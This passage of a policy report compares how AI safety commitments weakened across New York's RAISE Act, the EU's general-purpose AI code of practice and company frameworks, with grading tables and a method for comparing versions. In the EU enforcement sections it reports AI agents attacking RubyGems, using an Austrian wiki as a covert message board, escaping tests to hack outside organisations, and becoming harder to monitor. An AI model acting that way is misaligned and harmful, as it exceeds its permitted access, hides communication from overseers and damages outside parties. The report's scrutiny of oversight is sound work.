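This doesn't establish why Hochul chose California's text. One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky of a "gut reaction" that the political fund had scared Hochul, but that is only a guess. The better evidence is that Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to SB 53, and Hochul proposed one. Lapowsky's sources said the redline went even further than Tech:NYC wanted, since the group had preferred some of the original language.

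### Which features survived

| Feature | Introduced | Passed | Amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: no release at unreasonable risk | Strong: the same | Middling: duties to publish, report and follow a self-written framework |
| Precision | Middling: "unreasonable" is open to argument, but protocols had to be checkable | Middling: testing described in detail, but no rule that protocols be checkable | Middling: exact deadlines, and frameworks "in detail" |
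| Scope | Strong: release and internal use, whatever the company's revenue | Strong: the same | Middling: internal use included, but the main duties need high revenue |
| Verification | Strong: yearly audits, and unredacted protocols for the attorney general | Middling: nearly unredacted protocols for the state, but no audits | Middling: a dedicated office and incident reports, but no audits |
| Consequence | Strong: no release, with large fines | Strong: no release, with smaller fines | Middling: small fines |
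| Revisability | Middling: companies could rewrite protocols without reasons, but not the duty | Middling: the same | Middling: companies must justify changes to frameworks within 30 days |

The legislature was mostly responsible for weakening verification, while the governor's rewrite weakened obligation, scope and consequence. The rewrite also removed two provisions that were useful to the state. Under the June text, officials could demand a protocol with almost nothing blacked out, and companies had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

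In return, New York gained some of the better parts of SB 53, including the duties to comply with the framework, justify changes to it and send summaries of risk assessments of internal use to the state. The law also now covers the risk of somewhat smaller disasters, those with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These changes improve the law, but they don't replace the ban.

The RAISE Act adds a second enforcer, which makes signing the redline more valuable than one of Lapowsky's sources suggested. The source saw little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill, because the largest developers already had to follow SB 53. But if a company changes its framework without publishing a reason, as xAI appears to have done in June 2026, California's attorney general may decide not to sue. From January, New York's attorney general could bring a case over a similar change.

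### Ready for January

New York has spent the autumn preparing to implement the law. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's new AI oversight office, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

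The duties to register, publish frameworks and report incidents take effect on 1 January 2027, along with the fines. A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without registering can be fined $1,000 a day. The amended law doesn't forbid companies to run models that are too dangerous, and this rule against operating without registration is the closest it comes to the original ban.

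The sponsors are still trying to restore the audits. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would have an outside verifier check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework and where the framework needed more detail. The verifier, not the company, would publish a summary, and from 2029 the state would have to accredit verifiers. The bill does not appear to have passed.

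Hochul has also moved towards stricter rules. In September she said she would explore ways to build on the act and raised the idea of a "kill switch" for AI systems. The White House opposes such state laws, and Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge them in court.

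## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

California and New York let developers write most of their own safety rules, then fine them for breaking those rules. The European Union's AI Act instead places general duties on the developers of the most capable models, whatever those developers have promised. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way.

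The code went through drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text appeared in July 2025. Its drafters dropped a plan to attach performance indicators to the commitments but made the text more exact in other places. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the legal duties that underlie the code since August 2026.

### The law behind the code

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. Article 55 gives the companies that provide these models four duties:

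- test the models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using them;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

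These duties apply to every provider, but Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which thieves a company's security should be able to stop. The code was supposed to fill in these details. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns severe risks. A company that doesn't sign has to meet the same duties in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

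California's law gave companies an incentive to write vague frameworks. The EU's arrangement weakens that incentive because a company must still reduce the risk itself. Drafts of the code described it as a guide and warned that following it was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that gaps in it did not release anyone from the duty to deal with systemic risks.

### Who wrote it and who had access

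The AI Office chose 13 experts to chair four working groups and write the code. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office picked them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

The opening consultation on the code drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354, and one on the second drew 336. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

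AI developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, starting before the first draft appeared. Civil society groups could join the working groups and send written comments, but in March 2025, with one round of drafting left, the chairs were still planning to invite them to additional workshops.

The companies had an extra, earlier channel, which doesn't establish what they achieved with it. The drafters credited feedback in general with "substantial changes", but when they announced their most important cut, the removal of the performance indicators, they didn't name anyone who had asked for it. Companies had a motive to oppose the indicators because they would have had to meet them. The drafters also had possible reasons of their own for the cut, since they were short of time and had struggled to write the indicators.

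### The missing performance indicators

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) proposed three layers of detail. Broad measures would contain narrower sub-measures, and key performance indicators would show that a company had carried them out. For example, a sub-measure might require sufficient outside testing before release, and an indicator might specify how many weeks the testers should have.

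The drafters wanted several indicators for each sub-measure on a severe risk. They also suggested a formula that closely resembles an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, guided by indicators Z.

Most of the indicators did not exist yet. The drafters said the gaps reflected a lack of time and were not a final decision. The third draft, in March 2025, had no indicators, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead. They also dropped the X, Y, Z formula from their drafting principles.

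Better reporting helps a regulator, but it doesn't replace an indicator. A report can show that outside testers had five days with a model, but without an indicator to settle whether five days was enough, the company and the AI Office can each apply their own standard.

Removing the indicators made the code less precise, and the reporting duties only partly compensate for this. There is a reasonable case against indicators, because a fixed number may be out of date within months and companies may meet it while missing its purpose. Both drafts warn against relying on poor proxies, but the drafters didn't give this as their reason for the cut. They described the aims of the third draft as a simpler structure, clarifications and essential details. They did at least announce the cut openly, which Google DeepMind and xAI often failed to do when they weakened their frameworks.

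Several general commitments and principles also changed between the two drafts.

| Subject | November 2024 | March 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | "continuously and thoroughly identifying" them | "selecting and further characterising" those significant enough to need more work | More choice for companies |
| Timing of assessments | Continuously, through a model's whole life | "at appropriate points" in its life | More choice for companies |
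| Level of risk | Below an intolerable level, then reduced further | "within acceptable levels" | Mixed |
| Alternative methods | Simpler rules for small companies | Recognition for any less burdensome method that is demonstrably as safe | More flexible |
| Updates to the code | The AI Office may encourage them | The same, but signatories have to sign them | Harder to tighten |

These changes are weaker evidence of dilution than they appear, because in March the drafters moved the details into separate documents. A loose general commitment could therefore still come with strict measures. The clause on updates matters regardless of those details. It prevents officials from rewriting a company's promises without its consent, but it also lets a company keep an old version of the code while its models become more dangerous.

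### Which risks companies must assess

The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of AI to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Companies were to treat all six as systemic risks and decide which were particularly relevant to each model. The list was wider than those in most company frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear weapons five months later, and Anthropic dropped nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026.

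The list covered some threats to fundamental rights more firmly than others. Discrimination was one of the six risks, and the entry on persuasion mentioned human rights, election interference and democratic values. Other threats to rights, such as mass surveillance and large-scale invasions of privacy, appeared only among further risks that companies "may" identify. A company could assess discrimination and ignore surveillance without departing from that part of the draft. By March, the general commitment let companies select which risks were significant enough for further work, which gave them more discretion over how much attention to give rights.

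The code may still lead companies to consider some risks that they would otherwise drop. The most likely reason OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation is that European rules required it to.

### Outside testing

The first draft went further on outside testing than any voluntary pledge of the time. Under it, companies "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. After release, they were to let independent researchers study their models, and might promise not to retaliate against legitimate research. Outsiders were also to confirm key test results, especially for the most severe risks.

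But the broader measure covering these duties called for outside assessment only "as appropriate". The drafters also left room for exceptions, asking readers when testing before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how the code should allow for the shortage of experienced evaluators.

The draft also let companies do less if a new model had the same capabilities as models already in use. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with those of its rivals, but the draft set stricter conditions. It required the existing models to have been safe in practice, with adequate safeguards and no significant systemic harm. Google removed a similar condition from its security rules in September 2025. The exception makes sense for a slightly improved version of a safe model. It becomes risky when the company itself decides that two models are similar enough, because outside testing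 is one of the best ways to discover that they aren't.

Outside testing remained a priority for the Commission. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that when the Commission sent its first formal questions to providers in August 2026, it asked, among other things, how they allow independent testing.

### Protecting models from theft

The first draft required companies to describe how they would protect the weights of unreleased models, along with other secrets needed to train or use them. Protection had to start during development, before a company had done enough testing to decide on a release. This order is sensible because a company that waits for test results before improving its security leaves the weights exposed while it knows least about the danger.

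The draft was much less firm about what the protection should include. It said security "could entail" encryption-like protection for stored and moving data, strict access controls, simulated attacks, accredited reviews and screening for insider threats. None of these was compulsory, and the draft didn't set a minimum such as one of RAND's security levels. The drafters asked readers which standards to use.

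Insider screening would have been a useful requirement. In May 2025, two months before the final code, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats covered by its own security standard. With only a list of possible measures, a company could narrow its defences in this way and still argue that its security was proportionate. Regulators would then have to rely on the Act's own duty of "adequate" protection. The Commission's first questions to companies also covered how they protect their models from security threats.

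### What the public and the regulator see

Under the first draft, companies would publish their safety frameworks and a safety report for each model. They could black out information only if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. This test is fairly strict, although the company would be the first to apply it.

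A less prominent clause required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used internally to decide on development or release. The regulator would therefore see the uncertainty, though the public might still see a document that showed less of it, as happened with Anthropic's estimate of research acceleration in 2026.

The March draft shortened the general commitment on frameworks from November's "adopting, implementing, and making available" a framework to "adopting and implementing" one. This was one of 16 safety commitments, so the edit alone doesn't prove that the March draft had dropped the duty to publish, but publication was no longer part of the basic promise to have a framework.

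### From Seoul's duty to stop to a list of conditions

The drafters named the Seoul commitments among their sources, and the first draft reflected those commitments by requiring companies to define at least one tier of severity at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

The code's first draft contained a weaker version of Seoul's duty to stop at that level of risk. Each company would write down the conditions in which it would stop developing a model, withdraw it or delete it, and those in which it could carry on. The conditions for carrying on might include "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis".

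Suppose a company finds that a model could help novices make a biological weapon and that its safeguards often fail. Under the Seoul text, the company should stop. Under the draft, it could continue by arguing that the model's medical benefits outweigh the danger, as long as its framework allowed this. It would have to show its analysis to the AI Office before the decision, which is more scrutiny than Seoul provided. But the draft still weakened the duty to stop, because an argument about benefits is not evidence that the duty was mistaken.

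### What the final text strengthened

The final code still lets companies define their own risk tiers, but it requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to lie beyond what the model can already do. The first draft required a tier for intolerable risk, but did not say that companies must be able to measure it or that the model must not yet have reached it.

This resembles a promise that Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy in March 2025, which was to define the tests for the next level before reaching it. By signing the code, Anthropic has accepted a version of that promise again, in a text it cannot rewrite alone.

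The final text is also more specific about who is responsible for risk. The first draft called for "adequate ownership" at executive and board level, and offered a risk committee as an example. The final version requires companies to define and assign four responsibilities, and to describe in their frameworks who holds each one: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 refers to clearly defined responsibilities but doesn't specify who holds them, so on its own it would not meet this requirement.

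Companies must also give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and their management bodies must supervise this. Such a requirement would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received its promised share of computing power. People can still disagree about what is "appropriate", and a further duty to promote a "healthy risk culture" is harder to test.

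In October 2026 the European Commission published a guide to these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It interprets the rules using their wording, their purpose and related law, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but it partly serves the purpose that the drafters had planned for performance indicators. The guide also shows an advantage of having a regulator, because a public body rather than the company has begun to interpret the vague parts.

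### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The German trade report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on that date.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
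| 92 | Evaluate models and demand access to them |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine companies for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers.

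Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding, and could do so without changing their wording. In the American cases, commitments mostly became weaker on the way into law.

| Feature | The Act and the code, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: the Act binds every provider, though signing the code is optional |
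| Precision | Middling: measurable tiers and defined responsibilities, but much depends on "adequate" and "appropriate" |
| Scope | Strong: development, release and use, though experts dispute the position of unreleased models |
| Verification | Strong: officials can demand documents and test models |
| Consequence | Strong: large fines, and orders to withdraw or recall models |
| Revisability | Middling: companies can't change the Act, but they write their own frameworks |

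This is the strongest of the seven arrangements on paper, mainly because the Act provides for fines, which the code alone would not. Verification still depends in practice on how many people do the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen notes that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Mätzler writes that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had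 access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

Incident reporting has worked less well. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when. In May, OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required for that attack. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not fine providers until three months later.

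### Models that escape before release

Several of the models in these incidents were still in testing, and the Act is a product law built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped from a test.

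The Commission says the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The wording of Article 55 supports this, because it lists development, sale and use as separate sources of risk. The third draft of the code also called for companies to begin assessing and reducing risks during development.

The AI Office's powers are less certain than the duties. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office can use those powers on unreleased models. A recall, for instance, does little about a model that hasn't been released. An order to reduce risk would be more useful, since it could change how a company runs its tests. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators might restrict internet access for a company's models until the company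 fixes its safety problems. Pandit also warned that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another.

Pandit proposed checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the code. OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, have agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Officials can ask specific questions about those promises, even where the AI Act's general terms are open to dispute.

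### What the digital omnibus changed

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and the Commission gained its powers over them on schedule.

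The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, which has applied since December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. In 2024 the code's drafters had asked how their list of systemic risks should treat such material. The ban is firmer than a risk assessment could be, but it covers AI systems and doesn't replace a model provider's duties under Article 55.

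By early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to go further, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

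## Signs of dilution in the text

Comparing versions shows how a single policy or bill changed. Two broader assessments show how common vague or weakened promises are among AI companies.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The more detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept.

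The assessment consisted of 780 judgments, one for each company on each criterion. For each, the researchers published a score from 0 to 100 percent, their reasoning, quotations from the frameworks and a suggested improvement. Companies scored lower for saying they "may consider" an action than for saying they "will" take it.

The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 54, but 51 is the average of the four headings in its results.)

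The scores are low partly because of the standard chosen, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. The gap between 18 and 51 is more informative, because every practice behind the higher figure already appears in some AI company's framework. The gap is widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and combining the best practices would score 75. Companies can borrow a risk committee or an internal audit from banking. The figures for risk analysis were 17 and 28 percent, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

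On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are further from having to keep them. The scores also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed, so a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to matter. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

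### A report card on pausing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' practices as well as their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, and no company got more than a C+.

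The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". This is accurate for Anthropic but too simple for the other three. OpenAI added a competitor clause, but it also stated its duty to halt in blunter terms. Meta removed the words about stopping from one sentence, and it is unclear whether it kept the duty. Google DeepMind retreated, but from a weaker promise. In its first framework, from May 2024, it promised that if safeguards weren't ready, it would either put deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. In version 2.0 it wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause, and it later removed that statement too.

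Several reviewers have strong public views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that the reviewers Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In comments the institute published with the index, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Russell said they were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

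Some indicators also reflect the institute's priorities. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own.

None of this makes the finding about pauses wrong, and anyone can check it against the frameworks. The letter grades are harder to check because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The index also does not independently confirm SaferAI's results, because its section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the reviewers did their own grading.

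An overall grade can also hide the loss of a specific promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. By the following July, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause and Meta had cut its sentence about stopping, yet their grades had risen to B- and C-. Improvements elsewhere in both frameworks may justify the higher grades.

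### Verbs, numbers and names

Seven kinds of edit recur in the cases, and each can have an innocent explanation. The easiest to spot is a weaker verb. xAI, for example, weakened its obligation when it changed "would" notify the police to "may". The company may have had a decent reason, since a rigid duty can have bad results. But a drafter who wants a particular exception can write it down, for example "will notify the police unless the threat has already passed". If the new text doesn't name an exception, the company has made the whole duty optional.

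The choice of verb matters most in promises to pause development. In SaferAI's study, none of the twelve frameworks scored above 50 percent for a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 percent or less.

Replacing a number with an adjective makes a commitment less precise. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped its example of a doubled pace of AI progress and kept only the word "substantially". A company that drops a number because it measured the wrong thing should be able to offer a better test or explain why none exists. Checking how close the company's models were to the old limit also helps. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the limits on cyber tests in the company's draft framework. The final version, published a month later, omitted those limits. This doesn't establish why xAI removed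 them, especially since the draft applied only to future models, but it makes the lack of an explanation more serious.

Google DeepMind also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". The new wording is less precise and also harder to verify, because an outsider can ask whether a named council met and what it decided. A reorganisation could plausibly justify removing a name, so the sign of dilution is that the new text no longer assigns the power to anyone identifiable, even by job title. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

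### Describing and deferring

A duty to take safety measures can become a duty to describe whatever measures a company takes, as happened between California's SB 1047 and SB 53. This weakens the company's obligation and usually the consequences of failing to meet it. The change can be justified, because legislators may not know what to require until companies have disclosed more.

A reader can test for dilution by imagining the most alarming disclosure a company could honestly make under the text, and asking what the company would then have to do. If it would not have to do anything, the text no longer contains a duty to act. If legislators meant disclosure as a first stage, the law should also state who will study the reports and when the legislature will reconsider the rules.

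A company can also promise to work out its safeguards later, as Anthropic did with ASL-4. Deferral weakens precision. It also undermines consequence, because nobody can tell whether undefined safeguards are in place. Deferral is especially common for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models with the most advanced ability to undermine human control. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

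Unfinished research is a fair excuse for leaving some safeguards undefined. It is a weaker excuse for security, because companies can borrow established methods for protecting valuable data. SaferAI's results fit this explanation, since the best practices combined would score 74 percent for security but only 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. In a real plan, the company promises to define the safeguards before a model's capabilities require them, and to go no further if it hasn't.

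### Rivals and missing clauses

Some clauses, such as OpenAI's competitor clause, measure a company's risk against its rivals' models. These clauses weaken the company's obligation and let the standard fall without any edit to the text, so comparing versions won't reveal the later decline.

A company can reasonably argue that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage companies whose rivals are less careful. A clause based on this reasoning should still set minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do, and require the company to announce when it relies on the comparison. These clauses don't always mention competitors. Meta's old threshold made the comparison with the word "uniquely". Other terms worth searching for are "marginal", "incremental", "net new" and "widely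 available".

Silent deletions can weaken any feature of a commitment, and they are the hardest changes to notice because they leave no new wording to object to. OpenAI's continuing search for unknown risks disappeared from the text this way. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored above 10 percent for having a process to find unfamiliar kinds of risk.

A missing clause may have moved to another document or merged with one that serves the same purpose. Readers can check by searching all the company's current policies for a clause that serves that purpose. If they find one, they still need to compare its strength with the original's and ask whether the company can now change it more easily.

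### How to compare two versions

Anyone with both complete texts and a spreadsheet can make the comparison.

1. Collect both versions, including footnotes, appendices and any policies they rely on. Anthropic put important exceptions in footnotes. Don't start with the change log, because Anthropic and OpenAI both left important changes out of theirs.
2. Split the old version into single promises, one to a row. Record who must do what, when and for which models, who checks, and what happens if the company fails. "We will test our safeguards and publish the results" is two promises.
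3. Find the counterpart of each promise in the new version and mark it unchanged, reworded, moved or missing. Software that highlights changed words helps, but only if the company hasn't reorganised the document.
4. Search again for every missing promise, this time by what it did. A search for "red team" in xAI's August 2025 framework finds a match, but the sentence is about sharing documents, and the promise of outside testing has gone. METR's list of common elements, which includes the timing of evaluations and arrangements for accountability, can help to identify whole topics that have vanished.
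5. List every promise in the new version that has no counterpart in the old one. Without this step, the comparison can find losses but will miss most gains.
6. Grade each pair of promises on the six features. Two people should do this separately and then discuss where they differ.
7. For each feature that became weaker, look for the company's reason in the change log and announcements. Ask whether outsiders can check the reason and whether it explains that particular change.
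8. Run the same scenario through both versions. For example, a model crosses a threshold a week before its planned release and its safeguards are failing. Write down what each version requires the company to do.

The advice to grade separately and then discuss comes from Delphi studies, one of three methods proposed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). In a Delphi study, experts submit grades, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. The other two methods are surveys of outside researchers and audits with access to confidential information. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and the paper concedes that many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively.

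They also count regular revision as a strength, because a framework should absorb new findings, so the number of versions is not in itself a sign of dilution. An unchanged text also does not prove that a commitment has kept its strength, as OpenAI's reading of its safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

### The seven cases side by side

Each cell gives the grades for the first and last texts, or a single grade if they are the same. The pledges also have a middle grade for Seoul where it differs. California's row runs from the final SB 1047 to SB 53, and New York's from the bill as introduced to the amended law. The EU's row shows current grades only.

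| Case | Obligation | Precision | Scope | Verification | Consequence | Revisability | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong → middling | Middling | Middling | Weak → middling | Strong → weak | Weak | Regular Risk Reports, some with outside review |
| OpenAI | Strong → middling | Middling | Middling | Middling → weak | Strong | Weak | Protections against misalignment |
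| Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta | Middling | Middling → weak | Middling | Weak | Middling | Weak | Google covers manipulation; Meta's thresholds are easier to reach |
| Pledges to governments | Middling | Weak → middling | Middling → strong → middling | Weak → middling | Weak → strong → weak | Middling → weak | Outside auditors, with a date for hiring them |
| California | Strong → middling | Middling | Strong → middling | Strong → middling | Strong → middling | Middling | Fines without waiting for harm |
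| New York | Strong → middling | Middling | Strong → middling | Strong → middling | Strong → middling | Middling | An office that can write regulations |
| European Union | Strong | Middling | Strong | Strong | Strong | Middling | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The shared row for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta is a rough average, so it doesn't show where their commitments moved in opposite directions. xAI's latest framework contains a firmer overall duty than its draft did, while Meta's promise to stop has become less explicit. The grades are also too coarse to show smaller changes. For example, the European drafters dropped their performance indicators, but the code still gets a middling grade for precision.

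Between the first and last texts, 14 grades fell and three rose. These counts do not estimate how often safety commitments weaken. Eight of the falls come from California and New York, which are closer to one case than two because New York largely adopted California's text. California's row also compares a bill that never took effect with a law that did.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because several are well known because something in them got weaker. Most also begin with an ambitious text, which was easier to weaken than to strengthen. Evidence of strengthening is easier to find elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute points to Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, a requirement that both California and New York dropped. The cases also leave out seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

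SaferAI's sample is fairer because it includes companies that published a framework, whether or not they later weakened it. Stelling and colleagues tracked revisions at two of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, and found weaker commitments at both. But two companies are too few to show how often commitments weaken, and the researchers' tables of revisions list only changes that lowered scores, so they omit Google's new threshold for manipulation, for example.

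A better estimate would start with every framework in force on a given date, follow all later versions and count gains as carefully as losses. It would also test the seven signs on new material. The signs come from these cases, so finding them here does not show how well they would distinguish dilution from correction elsewhere.

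## Why commitments are revised, and the institutional signs

Comparing two texts can show that a commitment got weaker, but not why. Four explanations fit at least some of the cases. Companies may be responding to competition, may have learned that the original promise was wrong, may fear fines and lawsuits, or may have influenced the people who draft public rules. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

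| Explanation | When the text should change | Which way it should change | What reason its makers should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | When rivals catch up, or a threshold is about to become expensive | Costly promises weaken, cheap ones survive | Rivals' conduct, or none |
| Learning | After tests, incidents or failed attempts to comply | Either way, with a better rule replacing the old one | A specific one that outsiders can check |
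| Fear of liability | When a law is approaching or has just taken effect | Towards wording that is hard to violate | Little, since lawyers could use it in court |
| Industry influence | Between drafts of a law, code or pledge | Towards what companies already do or have asked for | Feasibility, consistency or "feedback" |

### Learning or competition?

What companies have learned explains some revisions well. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after struggling with the old one, and OpenAI replaced a method of checking safeguards after coming to see the method as flawed. Both companies gave reasons that a specialist could assess.

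If a company revises its rules only to correct mistakes, it should tighten some and loosen others. But Anthropic revised its AI research threshold three times in 2026, and each revision loosened the commitment by excluding an easier way of meeting the threshold. This counts against the view that the company was only correcting mistakes, though not decisively. Developers wrote their first frameworks with almost no experience, and if most of those early promises were too ambitious, correcting them would mostly mean loosening them.

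The timing of a revision also doesn't settle whether the company was fixing a flawed rule or responding to commercial pressure. A company tends to discover a rule's flaws when it first has to apply it, which is also when the rule first costs it money. The replacement is better evidence, because a company that only wants to relieve commercial pressure doesn't need one. xAI, for example, published no replacement for the two numerical limits it removed in June 2026.

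The best evidence that competition leads companies to revise commitments is that Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its general pause commitment. The company also conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, so competition can weaken a promise before a rival makes it hard to keep. The changes Anthropic made fit this explanation too, since it gave up a demanding promise to stop and added promises to report, which are much easier to keep.

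Competition explains other events less well. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security in April 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back important work later that year. Competition may still explain why they mostly did so without promising to do the same next time.

### Fear of liability

OpenAI's separate document for California's SB 53 omits several of the Preparedness Framework's strictest promises, as one would expect from a company worried about fines. xAI's June 2026 framework also fits this explanation, though less obviously. Its promise to proceed only at acceptable risk sounds firm, but there are no published limits for a court to apply.

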